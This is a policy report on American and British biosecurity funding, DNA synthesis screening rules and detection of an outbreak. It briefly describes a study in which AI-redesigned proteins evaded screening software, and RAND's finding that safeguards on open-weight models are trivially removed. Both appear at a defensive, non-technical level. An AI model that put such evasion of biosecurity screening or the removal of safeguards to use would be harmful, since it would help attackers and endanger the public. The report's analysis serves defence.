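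Trump's budget request alarmed people who work on biosecurity. CSIS warned of its proposed cuts of $18 billion at the NIH and $3.6 billion at the CDC. It would also have cut $361 million from BARDA, more than a third of its budget, and $100 million from Project BioShield. Congress refused, and gave BARDA and Project BioShield slightly more than before. The law left American biosecurity spending roughly level, so the request was a poor guide to actual spending.

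What the money buys can change even when total spending stays level. In August 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, cancelled about $500 million of BARDA's work on mRNA vaccines against respiratory viruses. Manufacturers can adapt mRNA vaccines to a new pathogen faster than most older kinds of vaccine, so the cancellation weakened the ability to respond to a novel agent more than the change in BARDA's annual budget suggests.

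Two bills are competing for fiscal 2027. The House Appropriations Committee approved its version in June 2026 in a 34 to 28 party-line vote. Rock-Torcivia (2026) reports in *House puts $48.8 billion toward biomedical research, cuts CDC by $1 billion* that the bill would increase funding for Project BioShield and the stockpile but cut $237 million from hospital preparedness. ASPR's total budget would fall by only $44 million, so its other programmes would gain about $193 million between them. The CDC's budget would fall by $1 billion to $8.1 billion, with cuts to areas such as chronic disease and HIV prevention, but its programmes for readiness and emerging threats would gain $184 million.

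The House committee would therefore spend more on products and less on the hospitals that have to use them. This makes some sense for an attack with a known agent, where a stockpile of the right drug could save many lives. It makes less sense for an unknown agent, because nobody can stockpile the right drug in advance and patients would depend on ordinary hospital care for weeks or months.

Congress had still not enacted the fiscal 2027 sums when the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own text on 16 November, more than six weeks after the fiscal year had begun. The committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* recommends $209.9 billion in base funding for the same group of departments, about $20 billion more than the House committee's $189.3 billion.

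### Staff and offices

Congress kept the budgets level, but the White House lost most of the people who coordinated how agencies used them. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* reports on a Washington Post investigation from August 2026, which was based partly on three former officials. At the end of Joe Biden's presidency, about 30 people at the White House worked on biological security. They coordinated the agencies that deal with biological hazards and advised senior officials on science. The Trump administration cut the team in 2025, and at times nobody at the White House worked only on biosecurity.

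The administration also shut the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy and a health security unit in the National Security Council. It broke up the parts of the Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence director's office that dealt with biological threats. In spring 2026, after an Ebola outbreak began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, it reopened the pandemic office. Experts told the Post that this was not enough. Closing the office in a quiet year and reopening it during an outbreak is a small example of the panic and neglect criticized in the government's own 2022 strategy.

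A White House official replied that the administration's commitment was "clear and ongoing" and that it was strengthening Biden-era policies that had been too limited. The official did not answer questions about staffing. Some evidence supports the official's claim. A former health official who led the rapid production of COVID-19 vaccines now works at the Pentagon on using AI for biodefense, and in November 2026 the White House issued its policy on DNA orders. But Trump had called for that policy to be issued by August 2025, about fifteen months earlier. A staff shortage could plausibly explain the delay, though nobody has shown that it does.

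A comparison of budgets would not show the loss of a thirty-person office, because its salaries are tiny beside $3 billion for countermeasures. The staff of such an office are responsible for keeping the agency that detects an outbreak in contact with the agency that holds the drugs.

### The cost of testing AI models

The part of the government that tests AI models for biological dangers is also small. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates new models for national security risks. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, which also develops standards and test data for companies that screen DNA orders. The administration's 2025 AI Action Plan gave both bodies more to do.

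In the same year, the administration asked Congress to cut NIST by $325 million, nearly 30% of its budget, a contradiction that CSIS criticised. The request would have removed nearly 500 jobs at an agency that already struggles to match what AI companies pay. The administration justified the cut by pointing to NIST's work on climate, and CSIS thought CAISI would probably escape the worst of it. Nabi writes that CAISI faced a 35% cut, but CSIS found it unclear how the reduction would fall on individual offices, so that figure is uncertain. Both sources describe the fiscal 2026 request. NIST's money for fiscal 2027 is in a separate bill, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science* (2026), which was still a committee draft on 12 November.

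Experts at Johns Hopkins University have recommended at least $8 million to $10 million a year for NIST's AI safety work, according to Nabi. The upper figure is about a third of 1% of the combined funding for BARDA, Project BioShield and the stockpile. A vaccine trial costs far more than a model evaluation, so this gap is not a reason to give testing an equal share. But a cut that would be negligible in the stockpile's budget could close a testing programme.

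The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls the country "woefully underinvested" in the ability to evaluate such risks. In July 2026 the commission made AI the sixteenth technology priority in its long-running plan for biodefense, and listed six areas for investment:

- surveillance and forecasting that use AI to spot unusual patterns in data on people, animals, plants and the environment
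- diagnostics, the discovery of countermeasures and planning for a response, all with AI's help
- forensic tools to trace where an agent came from and whether someone designed it with AI
- watermarks and other ways to trace sequences back to biological design tools
- secure facilities for testing AI models, including open ones, before release
- screening and monitoring of DNA suppliers, automated laboratories and desktop synthesis machines

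The commission gave no costs for the items on its list. The list also mixes two kinds of spending that politicians tend to announce under one name. Better surveillance and faster drug discovery use AI to fight disease, while model testing and watermarks address the danger from AI itself. A government can therefore spend a great deal on "AI biosecurity" and do almost nothing about the danger from AI models.

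### The British package

Britain's largest recent announcement mostly funds the use of AI as a tool. On 24 October 2026, four days before its annual budget update, the government said it would spend about £600 million on AI. The largest share went to biosecurity, according to CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*, ahead of £130 million for cyber defence and £120 million for the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* quotes the government as saying that AI's economic benefits depend on services that can withstand "cyber, biological and emerging AI-enabled threats".

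The biosecurity share is £165 million of public money. Of this, £100 million will set up the AI Biosecurity Lab and £65 million will pay for biological surveillance and for medical countermeasures against priority pathogens, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*.

The lab's first two tasks are to detect emerging biological threats earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures, according to the government's announcement, which The St Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted. Hindustan Times instead described the lab's second objective as ensuring that AI does not help anyone build a biological weapon. The official mission includes helping Britain to "prevent" biological threats, but neither of the first two tasks involves testing chatbots or restricting design tools.

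The lab will be an independent non-profit, and the government hopes that philanthropists will add to its funding. It will work with the public health, animal health and defence science agencies, and with the medicines regulator on emergency preparedness and rules for AI-designed drugs. A scientific advisory committee will support it, though the government gave no details of the committee when it announced the lab. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, sees a pattern of Britain building AI institutions outside its existing departments. Independence should make it easier for the lab to hire scientists at competitive pay and to work quickly. But it will have no hospitals, border controls or vaccine contracts of its own, so it will depend on other bodies to act on its findings.

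These sums are much smaller than what Britain had already committed. In June 2025 the UK government announced £1 billion for the next phase of a National Biosecurity Centre in Surrey, mainly to deal with animal disease. The government's *Network of National Biosecurity Centres* now presents the investment as part of a wider network of laboratories that covers "deliberate, accidental or naturally occurring" incidents. The Ministry of Defence is spending £580 million over four years on its Porton Down laboratory, including a new biodefense facility, according to Lab Design News' *Engineering the Vanguard*.

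The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy implementation report* lists a new Moderna factory for mRNA vaccines, a "Biothreats Radar" that gathers live data on biological incidents, and trials of metagenomic surveillance in hospitals and wastewater. The AI Biosecurity Lab will therefore join an existing system. This improves its chances of being useful, because faster methods of detecting outbreaks need samples to analyse.

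### What the AI companies contribute

Companies are supporting the lab in kind rather than in cash, though headlines often list their contributions as £200 million beside the government's £100 million. OpenAI has promised £100 million in computing and model credits, plus access to its most capable relevant models through the Rosalind Biodefense programme. Anthropic has promised up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British company that builds AI models for biology, will contribute research help and access to models, with no stated value.

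A credit lets the lab run a company's model without paying, up to a set amount at the company's own prices. The lab can't use it to pay a virologist or buy a sequencing machine. A credit also costs the company less than its face value, since the price of using a model normally includes a margin over the cost of running it. Credits the lab never uses are worth nothing to the public. Even at face value, Anthropic's promised share of about $134 million is roughly 1% of its operating expenses for the previous year, which CNA reports were more than $12 billion. The announcement does not give a period over which the lab will receive the credits.

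The offer still has value. A lab that analyses large amounts of genetic data with the best models could use up its credits quickly, and early access to restricted models may be worth more than the credits. But adding the two sums to get a "£300 million lab" would be misleading.

The arrangement also creates a conflict of interest. AI companies sell the products that give governments a new reason to worry about biological attack, and two of them will now supply an organisation meant to help defend against it. A lab that relies on their models may hesitate to publish findings that embarrass them, and its scientists will build their methods around products they would later have to buy. The companies can also point to the help they are giving when they argue against tighter rules on their models.

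The movement of people between government and industry adds to the discomfort. Matt Clifford, who praised the lab on Anthropic's behalf, used to be the prime minister's AI adviser. Such moves are common and don't imply wrongdoing. But they are more awkward for Britain than for most countries because, as Reid puts it, Britain is trying to act as an "honest broker" in monitoring and regulating AI.

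In support of the lab, Clifford argues that earlier detection and faster treatments will help people use AI safely. Defenders of the companies can add that the lab needs the companies' most capable models to do its job. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense similarly argues that US federal agencies need access to advanced commercial models to understand what those models can do. It also seems fair for firms that profit from AI to bear some of the cost of its risks. The lab will not regulate its suppliers, because testing their models is the AI Security Institute's job.

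This reply works well for the lab's first tasks, because the public and Anthropic both benefit if the lab finds a better vaccine with Anthropic's model. It would work less well if ministers asked the lab which company's model would help an attacker most. A public guarantee that the lab may report on its suppliers and use their competitors' models would remove much of the problem with little downside.

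### What the money is for

The table groups the main sums by purpose. The American amounts are annual, while most of the British ones cover investments over several years, so a combined total would be meaningless.

| Programme | Sum | Main purpose | Why the sorting is a judgement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BARDA | About $1 billion (fiscal 2024) | Any outbreak | Part of it goes to drugs against likely weapons |
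| CDC preparedness grants | $735 million (fiscal 2024) | Any outbreak | The grants began after the 2001 anthrax attacks |
| Strategic National Stockpile | About $980 million (fiscal 2024) | Any outbreak and deliberate attack | It holds ordinary medical supplies as well as anthrax and smallpox vaccines |
| Project BioShield | About $825 million (fiscal 2024) | Deliberate attack | Some of the listed agents also cause natural outbreaks |
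| Pentagon chemical and biological defence | $1.61 billion (requested, fiscal 2026) | Deliberate attack | It includes protection against chemical weapons |
| NIST's AI safety work | $8–10 million a year (recommended minimum) | AI as a danger | Much of the work concerns other risks, such as cyberattacks |
| British network of biosecurity centres | £1 billion | Any outbreak | Much of it is for animal disease |
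| Porton Down laboratory | £580 million over four years | Deliberate attack | Its scientists can also help in natural outbreaks |
| British surveillance and countermeasures | £65 million | Any outbreak | The government announced it as part of a response to AI |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million | Any outbreak, with AI as a tool | Its later work could include AI as a danger |
| Company credits for the lab | Up to £200 million, not cash | Any outbreak, with AI as a tool | Their real value depends on how much the lab uses |

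Project BioShield shows how much the categories overlap. The United States developed and stockpiled a newer smallpox vaccine mainly because it feared an attack, then used it in 2022 against mpox, a related disease that was spreading naturally. If the deliberate attack category were limited to money that would be wasted without terrorists, it would contain very little.

Most of this money pays for protection against disease in general rather than AI-enabled bioterrorism, though that protection would also help after such an attack. Of the American items, only the smallest directly addresses the danger from AI. None of the £165 million of British biosecurity money clearly does, although the AI Security Institute's separate funding does.

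### Whether pandemic money crowds out defence against attack

Junaid Nabi, a physician and senior fellow at the Aspen Institute, thinks this overlap is the problem. In an article for War on the Rocks, a national security website, he argues that a combined approach made sense while natural and weaponised pathogens had the same evolutionary limits. In his view, if attackers can use AI to design agents that avoid detection or defeat existing drugs, systems built for natural outbreaks will fail against them. Nabi says pandemic programmes "crowd out" money for tracking unusual equipment purchases, monitoring DNA orders and tracing the source of an attack.

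He compares about $20 billion for pandemic preparedness in fiscal 2024 with the CDC's $735 million of preparedness grants, and wrongly puts the grants at less than 3% of the total, when they would be 3.7%. More seriously, the $20 billion appears to match a one-off sum that President Biden requested that year and Congress did not approve. The grants are also a poor measure of defence against attack, because health departments use them for every kind of emergency. Project BioShield and the Pentagon's programme would be better measures. Together they come to about $2.4 billion a year, though part of that is for defence against chemical weapons.

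Crowding out also requires one programme to lose because another gains. The history of the stockpile suggests the opposite trade-off at least as strongly. After letters containing anthrax spores killed five Americans in 2001, federal biodefense funding rose from about $700 million to about $4 billion in a year. A congressional investigation in 2021 found that one company's anthrax vaccine had taken nearly half of the stockpile's budget over the previous decade. That left less for the masks and other general supplies that ran short during COVID-19. The House committee's bill for fiscal 2027 would likewise give more to Project BioShield and less to hospitals.

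Recent budget fights don't show a trade-off between pandemic spending and AI testing either. In its fiscal 2026 request, the administration tried to cut the CDC, BARDA, Project BioShield and NIST all at once. Someone who wanted to move money from pandemics to AI testing would have protected NIST. The measures Nabi wants are also cheap. The recommended funding for NIST's AI safety work is $10 million a year, or 0.05% of his $20 billion figure, so pandemic spending on any scale leaves room for it. The measures have lacked legal authority and political attention more than money, and a smaller pandemic budget would not provide that authority or attention.

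Nabi's point about capabilities is stronger than his point about money. Surveillance that looks for variants of known viruses in patients' samples could miss an agent that resembles no known pathogen, and a stockpiled drug may not work on a virus altered to resist it. But he concedes that current design tools cannot create a pandemic pathogen from scratch, and the AI-designed bacteriophages closely resembled known viruses. For now, his argument supports adding surveillance that doesn't depend on a list of known pathogens, but not dismissing the existing system as useless against an attack.

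Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the Pentagon agency that counters weapons of mass destruction, and Cassidy Nelson, a British biosecurity researcher, argue in TIME that AI companies' safety tests are similarly unbalanced, concentrating on pandemics and neglecting other attacks, such as those with chemicals or explosives. Their argument is reasonable, because tests cover only what someone decides to measure, and making a chemical weapon takes different skills from growing a virus. But it concerns company tests, so it is little help in judging whether public budgets are too large or too small.

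Al Mauroni, an American analyst of weapons-of-mass-destruction policy, replied to both articles in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*. He accepts that an AI model could help someone handle, grow and store an agent. But he thinks that obtaining the right strain and dispersing it effectively would remain serious obstacles, and that an angry loner would be more likely to use a gun. He asks how much the government should spend on "this remote chance of technical extremism" when a natural pandemic is far more likely and could affect tens of millions of people.

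That question is a good defence of the present balance, in which most of the money helps in any outbreak, but a weaker argument against small additions. Even if a natural pandemic is more likely, it doesn't follow that the next $10 million is best spent preparing for one, especially when billions already go to that and almost nothing goes to testing models. Mauroni is also generally sceptical about the quality of AI output, a view that current models have made harder to defend. His doubts about motive and dispersal don't depend on that view and are more persuasive.

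Nabi and Mauroni disagree most clearly about organisation. Nabi counts fifteen federal agencies with overlapping duties and wants to consolidate their work. He would have the Pentagon's research agency assess powerful design tools, and the Homeland Security office for countering weapons of mass destruction enforce DNA screening. Mauroni points out that this office no longer exists. He calls consolidation "exactly the wrong approach" and thinks separate agencies with narrow goals would do better, partly because Congress will not reorganise the committees that oversee them. Specialised agencies can work well, but someone has to make them share information and settle who pays for what. The White House team of about 30 did some of this until the administration cut the team, and rebuilding it would be much easier than merging fifteen agencies.

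## Tests of measures that stop an attack before it starts

Most American and British biosecurity spending goes to measures that help once an outbreak has begun. Stopping an attack before then depends mainly on private companies that build AI models or sell DNA, and governments influence these companies more through rules than through purchases. Synthesis screening, the checking of DNA orders and customers, is the most developed preventive measure.

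Screening of gene synthesis orders is older than today's AI. In 2002 scientists made poliovirus chemically, which showed that gene synthesis could be misused, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). Private companies developed screening software a few years later, and in 2009 suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium to agree on common safeguards. Membership is voluntary, and some suppliers have not joined.

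### How a supplier screens an order

A laboratory orders DNA by sending a supplier the sequence it wants as a string of letters. The supplier checks who the customer is and whether their institution and work are genuine. An order for part of a virus is unremarkable from a university virologist but should prompt questions if the buyer has no scientific affiliation.

Software then checks the sequence, usually by comparing it with databases of known pathogens and toxins. A worrying match is called a "sequence of concern". A match doesn't mean the customer intends harm, because researchers developing vaccines and tests also have to order pieces of dangerous viruses.

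Staff review the orders that screening software flags. In Gammack's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, the head of the American supplier Ansa Biotechnologies describes how staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* identifies this review as costly because typical software raises many false alarms. Suppose a supplier receives 100,000 orders a year, one of them malicious, and its software wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Staff would have to review about 1,000 orders to find the malicious one, assuming the software had flagged it at all. A stricter setting would miss fewer malicious orders but flag more harmless ones.

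If the review doesn't resolve the concerns about an order, the supplier refuses it and reports it to the authorities. The supplier also keeps a record so investigators can later trace a sequence to its buyer. American suppliers did this under guidance from the health department and, from 2024, a White House framework, an arrangement Gammack calls "largely an honor system".

### The test of AI-redesigned proteins

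Checking orders against a list works well for threats that resemble something on it, but AI design tools can propose sequences that don't. RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) therefore treats AI's help in evading biosecurity controls as a separate danger from its help in making a weapon.

The best-known test of this danger is a Microsoft-led study that Bruce Wittmann and colleagues published in *Science* in 2025. They used openly available AI tools to redesign harmful proteins and checked whether screening software would flag the results. According to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), the software did not reliably catch them, and the researchers then helped fix the problem. EA Crux Project's *Bioweapons*, a secondary summary, reports a detection rate of about 97% after the software update and says that gaps remain.

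That figure is encouraging, but it supports only limited conclusions, whether reassuring or alarming. Wittmann and colleagues worked only on computers and did not make the proteins. A redesigned protein may fold badly or lose the function that made the original dangerous, in which case missing it does no harm. Without laboratory work, nobody can say exactly how many of the missed designs would have worked. The test also left out the other steps of screening. In practice, a supplier would also have checked the customer, and a buyer whose orders are repeatedly flagged attracts attention even if one order is not flagged.

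However, the update responded to the design tools that existed at the time. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, was not convinced the fix would be enough. Endy and colleagues consider it an open question whether AI can more easily design a new harmful function or recognise one that nobody has seen before. CSIS also considers fixed lists insufficient if novel organisms become easy to design, though it judged that ability to be well beyond the AI systems of the time.

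The study concerned single proteins, so it is weak evidence about a pandemic virus, whose genome encodes many proteins that have to work together. Its practical lesson is that screening software needs regular testing and updating, so someone must be responsible for this.

### The American policy of November 2026

The White House gave that job to NIST, the federal standards agency, in NSTM-6, the DNA screening policy it issued on 5 November 2026. NSTM-6 replaces the 2024 framework and comes into full force in October 2027. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains how the policy works.

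Anyone who receives federal life sciences money, directly or through another recipient, must buy only from certified "Adherent Suppliers". To qualify, a supplier must check its customers, run orders through screening software that NIST has verified, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will write the standards and maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for deciding what belongs on it. It will also run red-team tests on suppliers and screening software, whereas the old framework relied largely on suppliers to attest to their own compliance.

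The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. A scientist who uses one doesn't have to order DNA from an outside company, so the usual check on orders doesn't happen. The 2024 framework dealt with the sale of these machines. The new policy goes further by requiring them to block any job that a verified screener has not authorised. It allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST must verify.

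Reporting will also become more systematic. Screening providers will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers will report concerns they could not resolve, so investigators will see reports from many companies.

The policy ties compliance to the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. A violator can lose funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Universities therefore have a strong reason to police their own purchases, which Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects to mean a great deal of work for biosafety officers.

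These penalties work only on people who want federal money, which is their main limit. A privately funded company or an individual can still buy from a supplier that screens nobody. The policy's text includes a hope that its rules will spread to all orders, but no way to enforce this. Suppliers with both federally funded and private customers may find it simpler to screen everyone, and Esvelt hopes they will, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to take on the cost.

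NIST's duties are also "subject to the availability of funding", and the administration had tried to cut the agency's budget a year earlier. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王方, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, reports that Endy called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but said NIST had a lot to do in a short time and no certainty about money. If NIST verifies software slowly or tests it rarely, the certificates will be less reliable. Because NSTM-6 is an executive-branch decision, a later president could weaken or withdraw it without asking Congress.

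### Two bills for the whole market

A law could cover the buyers whom NSTM-6 leaves out. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, proposed one in January 2026, and a bipartisan House bill followed in August.

The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741) would place the duty on sellers. It would cover anyone who sells synthetic DNA or RNA to people in the United States, and anyone who makes or resells the machines that synthesize it, regardless of the customer or the source of funding. The Commerce Department would have a year to write binding rules and would have to review them at least every two years. Suppliers would face audits and red-team tests at random intervals. Any that failed would get a grace period to fix the problems before they could lose their certification. A court could award damages of up to $500,000 against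 an individual and $750,000 against a company.

Several of the bill's provisions are meant to limit the burden on ordinary science. Suppliers could offer faster review to universities with a good record, and orders that clearly pose no danger could skip the customer check. Other provisions address the weakness that Wittmann and colleagues found. Officials could use a fast procedure to add a sequence to the list provisionally, and NIST would develop prototype models that predict what a sequence does, to help with designs that look unfamiliar.

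The stated purpose of the House bill, H.R. 10197, is to improve the security of DNA and RNA synthesis in "interstate and foreign commerce", according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). That wording is broader than the Senate bill's, which covers only suppliers to people in the United States. The difference matters because an attack prepared abroad with DNA made in America could still reach the United States. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, sees strengths in both bills and wants Congress to merge them into one that covers sales to both American and foreign customers.

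| | NSTM-6 | S. 3741 | H.R. 10197 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Date | Issued 5 November 2026 | Introduced 29 January 2026 | Introduced 31 August 2026 |
| Reach | Buyers with federal life sciences money | All who sell to people in the United States | Interstate and foreign commerce, by its stated purpose |
| Legal force | Executive policy, which a president can revise | A law, if Congress passes it | A law, if Congress passes it |
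| Position in mid-November 2026 | Phasing in until October 2027 | Not enacted | Not enacted, referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee |

Both bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January 2027. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative is already aiming for a law early in the next Congress. A third bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2026), would amend an existing research law to support screening.

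The delay comes despite support from the heads of the main AI developers. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI were among the signatories of a June 2026 open letter that asked Congress to make screening and recordkeeping mandatory within the session. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) names two think tanks, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), as the main organisers.

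FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) has an unusually broad group of supporters, including former national security officials of both parties, as well as Esvelt, Endy, Gammack and Sayash Kapoor, a researcher known for scepticism about AI companies' claims. They could agree partly because the letter doesn't depend on a shared view of AI. It concedes that the evidence on present biological risk is "genuinely mixed", and bases its case on how fast AI is improving and on a weakness that scientists had recognised for decades.

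The AI companies' support is welcome but commits them to little, since the duty would fall on another industry. A company chief who signs can be sincere and still prefer a rule for DNA suppliers to one for AI models. The suppliers who signed accept a real burden, though many already screen. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) warns of regulatory capture, where regulated firms shape a rule for their own benefit. Large suppliers might, for example, favour paperwork that a small one couldn't afford. Random tests by a public agency are a reasonable protection against this, because the agency would judge suppliers by what their screening catches.

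### RAND's nine measures

Even a perfect screening law would stop only some attackers. In August 2026 RAND published a strategy that combines screening with eight other measures, arguing that different kinds of attackers have to be stopped in different ways. The strategy focuses on preventing a release and sorts possible attackers into six profiles, from an individual or small group with few resources to a state with scientific capabilities close to those of the United States.

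| Purpose | Number of measures | What they include | Attackers they mainly affect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restrict information and AI tools | 3 | Safeguards for openly released models, managed access to sensitive AI systems | Individuals with little training or money |
| Restrict materials | 1 | Wider screening of products and customers | Individuals with little training or money |
| Detect misuse | 2 | Real-time monitoring of how people use AI models, shared warning signs | Capable attackers who can get round a single barrier |
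| Deter | 3 | Early warning, tracing of attacks, rapid response to outbreaks | Well-funded groups and states |

A lone individual depends on outside help, and may have no other way forward if a chatbot refuses to assist and a supplier refuses to sell. Such refusals barely slow a state programme, which has its own scientists and laboratories. But a state has a lot to lose, so it may hold back if it expects investigators to identify it or a quick response to make the attack pointless. RAND therefore counts outbreak response among the measures that deter attacks.

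ScholarPeer reports that RAND found some groups driven by ideology fairly easy to disrupt but hard to deter. The threat of being caught and punished probably won't deter a group that wants martyrdom or the end of the world, so the barriers to information and materials have to work.

RAND's own research suggests that the first barrier, safeguards on AI models, is weak for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, the strategy's lead author, describes a separate study of several such models. They were comparable in ability to the leading closed models, and the team found that removing their safeguards was trivial and cheap. Guerra is not sure developers will ever be able to build safeguards that resist tampering. Preventing an attack therefore depends more on controls on materials.

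Restricting biological data and design tools could also slow research. Much of this material is open because biologists use it to find treatments. Guerra proposes tiers of access, in which established scientists could use the most sensitive datasets and everyone could use the rest. Researchers already handle human genome data in a similar way to protect privacy. The system would work less well for a talented outsider with no institution, and it could not restrict data that people have already downloaded.

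The two detection measures are for attackers too capable to be stopped by a refusal. Such a person might leave small traces with an AI company, a DNA supplier and an equipment seller, and each trace would look like ordinary research. Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* reports RAND's view that the pattern becomes visible only when someone puts the traces together, which requires a central system that no single company or agency can provide. Such a system may be the best hope of catching a trained insider, whom screening alone would probably miss. It would also collect information about many innocent scientists, so its value depends on keeping false alarms low and the data secure.

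RAND expects the layers together to lower the risk meaningfully, but nobody has tested them as a system. The case for the strategy rests on reasoning about how attackers would behave and on tests of some of its parts. The hardest measures would take more than four years to build, and several would lose much of their effect if the United States acted alone. Screening is faster to put in place, since NSTM-6 is due to be in full force less than a year after the White House issued it.

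### Why screening needs a law more than a budget

Gigi Gronvall of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security considers screening necessary but sees it as one tool among many. 王方 reports several of Gronvall's reasons. The policy applies only in the United States. Its rules for benchtop machines cover new ones, while manufacturers are only encouraged to take back those already in use. Synthetic DNA is also not the only way to obtain a dangerous pathogen. Gronvall would put more resources into vaccines, hospitals and other preparations for a pandemic, whatever its cause.

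This objection matters because screening can stop only the attackers who need to order DNA, and nobody knows what share of them do. As an invented example, suppose that 60% of would-be attackers needed to order DNA and that screening stopped 80% of those. It would stop 48% of all attackers. Better software that stopped 97% of those who ordered DNA would raise the total to 58%, but no improvement in the software would affect the 40% who didn't need to order any.

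The disagreement is mostly about where additional money and political attention should go. Neither Gronvall nor Esvelt opposes screening. Esvelt thinks NSTM-6 will make misuse harder but finds some of its wording vague and its reach too narrow. Gronvall's centre praised the Senate bill when it appeared, and even the bill's sponsors present screening as a "stopgap" until the government has a fuller biosecurity strategy.

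The economic case for screening is good. Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026), in *Competitive Compliance*, cite a British analysis that put the security benefit at about £3.50 for every £1 spent, and they expect a broadly similar result in the United States. Two of the three work for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for screening laws. The ratio also depends on how likely an attack is and how many people it would kill, and nobody can measure either well. But screening would still pay for itself if the true benefit were only 30% of the estimate.

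It also applies to firms that a government can inspect far more easily than everyone with a laptop. A design can circulate without limit as a file, but most people who want the molecule have to go to a supplier or use a machine bought from a manufacturer.

Screening needn't take much public money from vaccines or hospitals, because suppliers and their customers bear most of its cost. But it lacks a way to make every supplier take part. Gammack points out that screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes means turning a customer away, so a firm that doesn't bother may win the business. An attacker needs only one such firm, so high standards at the others give limited protection. A subsidy could lower the careless firm's screening costs, but the firm would still have an incentive to accept doubtful orders. A legal duty to screen, enforced with inspections and fines, directly weakens that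 incentive.

NSTM-6 is a partial measure that enforces its rule through research grants the government already makes. This adds little cost, but the rule's coverage depends on the size of the federal research budget. If federal funding shrank and private funding grew, the policy would cover a smaller share of American biology. The Senate bill would avoid this problem because it regulates the seller.

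A law could also extend screening beyond the United States. The Senate bill would require foreign companies that sell to Americans to meet American standards. Hopkins expects many foreign suppliers to adopt those standards for access to such a large market, even without a treaty. The bill would have less effect on suppliers that never sell to Americans, so other governments' rules also matter. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are pursuing their own efforts.

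NIST still needs some public money to keep the list current, test the software against new AI designs and check whether suppliers do what they promise. This costs little compared with a vaccine programme. Fines don't deter a supplier that expects nobody to check, so Congress would have to fund the inspectors as well as pass the law.

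## Evidence on detecting and containing an outbreak

After someone releases a contagious agent, the death toll depends on how soon people detect it and how well they slow its spread until treatments arrive. The evidence on both comes from natural diseases, above all COVID-19, because no terrorist has started a pandemic.

### Example 1: fifteen days of warning

Suppose cases double every 5 days. Fifteen days is three doublings, so a system that detects the outbreak 15 days sooner does so when there are one-eighth as many cases. Over 100 days of unchecked growth, cases double 20 times, multiplying by 2²⁰, or about a million.

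This assumes a constant growth rate, with nobody changing their behaviour and no shortage of people left to infect. Real outbreaks eventually slow down, since 10,000 cases multiplied by a million would exceed the world's population. The eightfold difference also applies only at the moment of discovery, and officials lose all of it if they then wait 15 days to act.

### Sewage

People shed many viruses into the sewers, even if they feel well or never see a doctor. Most monitoring programmes test sewage by PCR, which is cheap and sensitive but finds only the pathogens a laboratory has chosen to look for. Since 2020 the United States has built a network of more than a thousand sampling sites, which mostly uses PCR, at a federal cost of over $500 million between 2021 and 2024. *The Case for Sustaining Wastewater Surveillance Capabilities in the U.S* (Nascimento de Lima, Williams and colleagues,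 2025) estimates that such a system could bring net benefits of nearly $1,500 per person, or about $500 billion nationwide, in the first year of a pandemic like COVID-19. The figure comes from a model, and the benefit would appear only if officials acted on the warning, but the network would repay its cost even if the true benefit were 1% of the estimate.

Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it needs no list of targets. Software compares the results with databases of known organisms, but a completely unfamiliar sequence would match nothing. To detect such sequences, Esvelt (2022), in *Delay, Detect, Defend*, proposed having software search for any sequence that keeps becoming more common, since anything that causes a pandemic carries genetic material and multiplies exponentially.

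Cost makes it difficult to find a rare virus in city sewage, because a laboratory has to pay for a large amount of data that is mostly irrelevant. Human viruses make up only about one in 10,000 of the sequences that laboratories read from sewage, according to *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses* (McLaren, 2026). Most of the rest come from bacteria, many of which live in the pipes.

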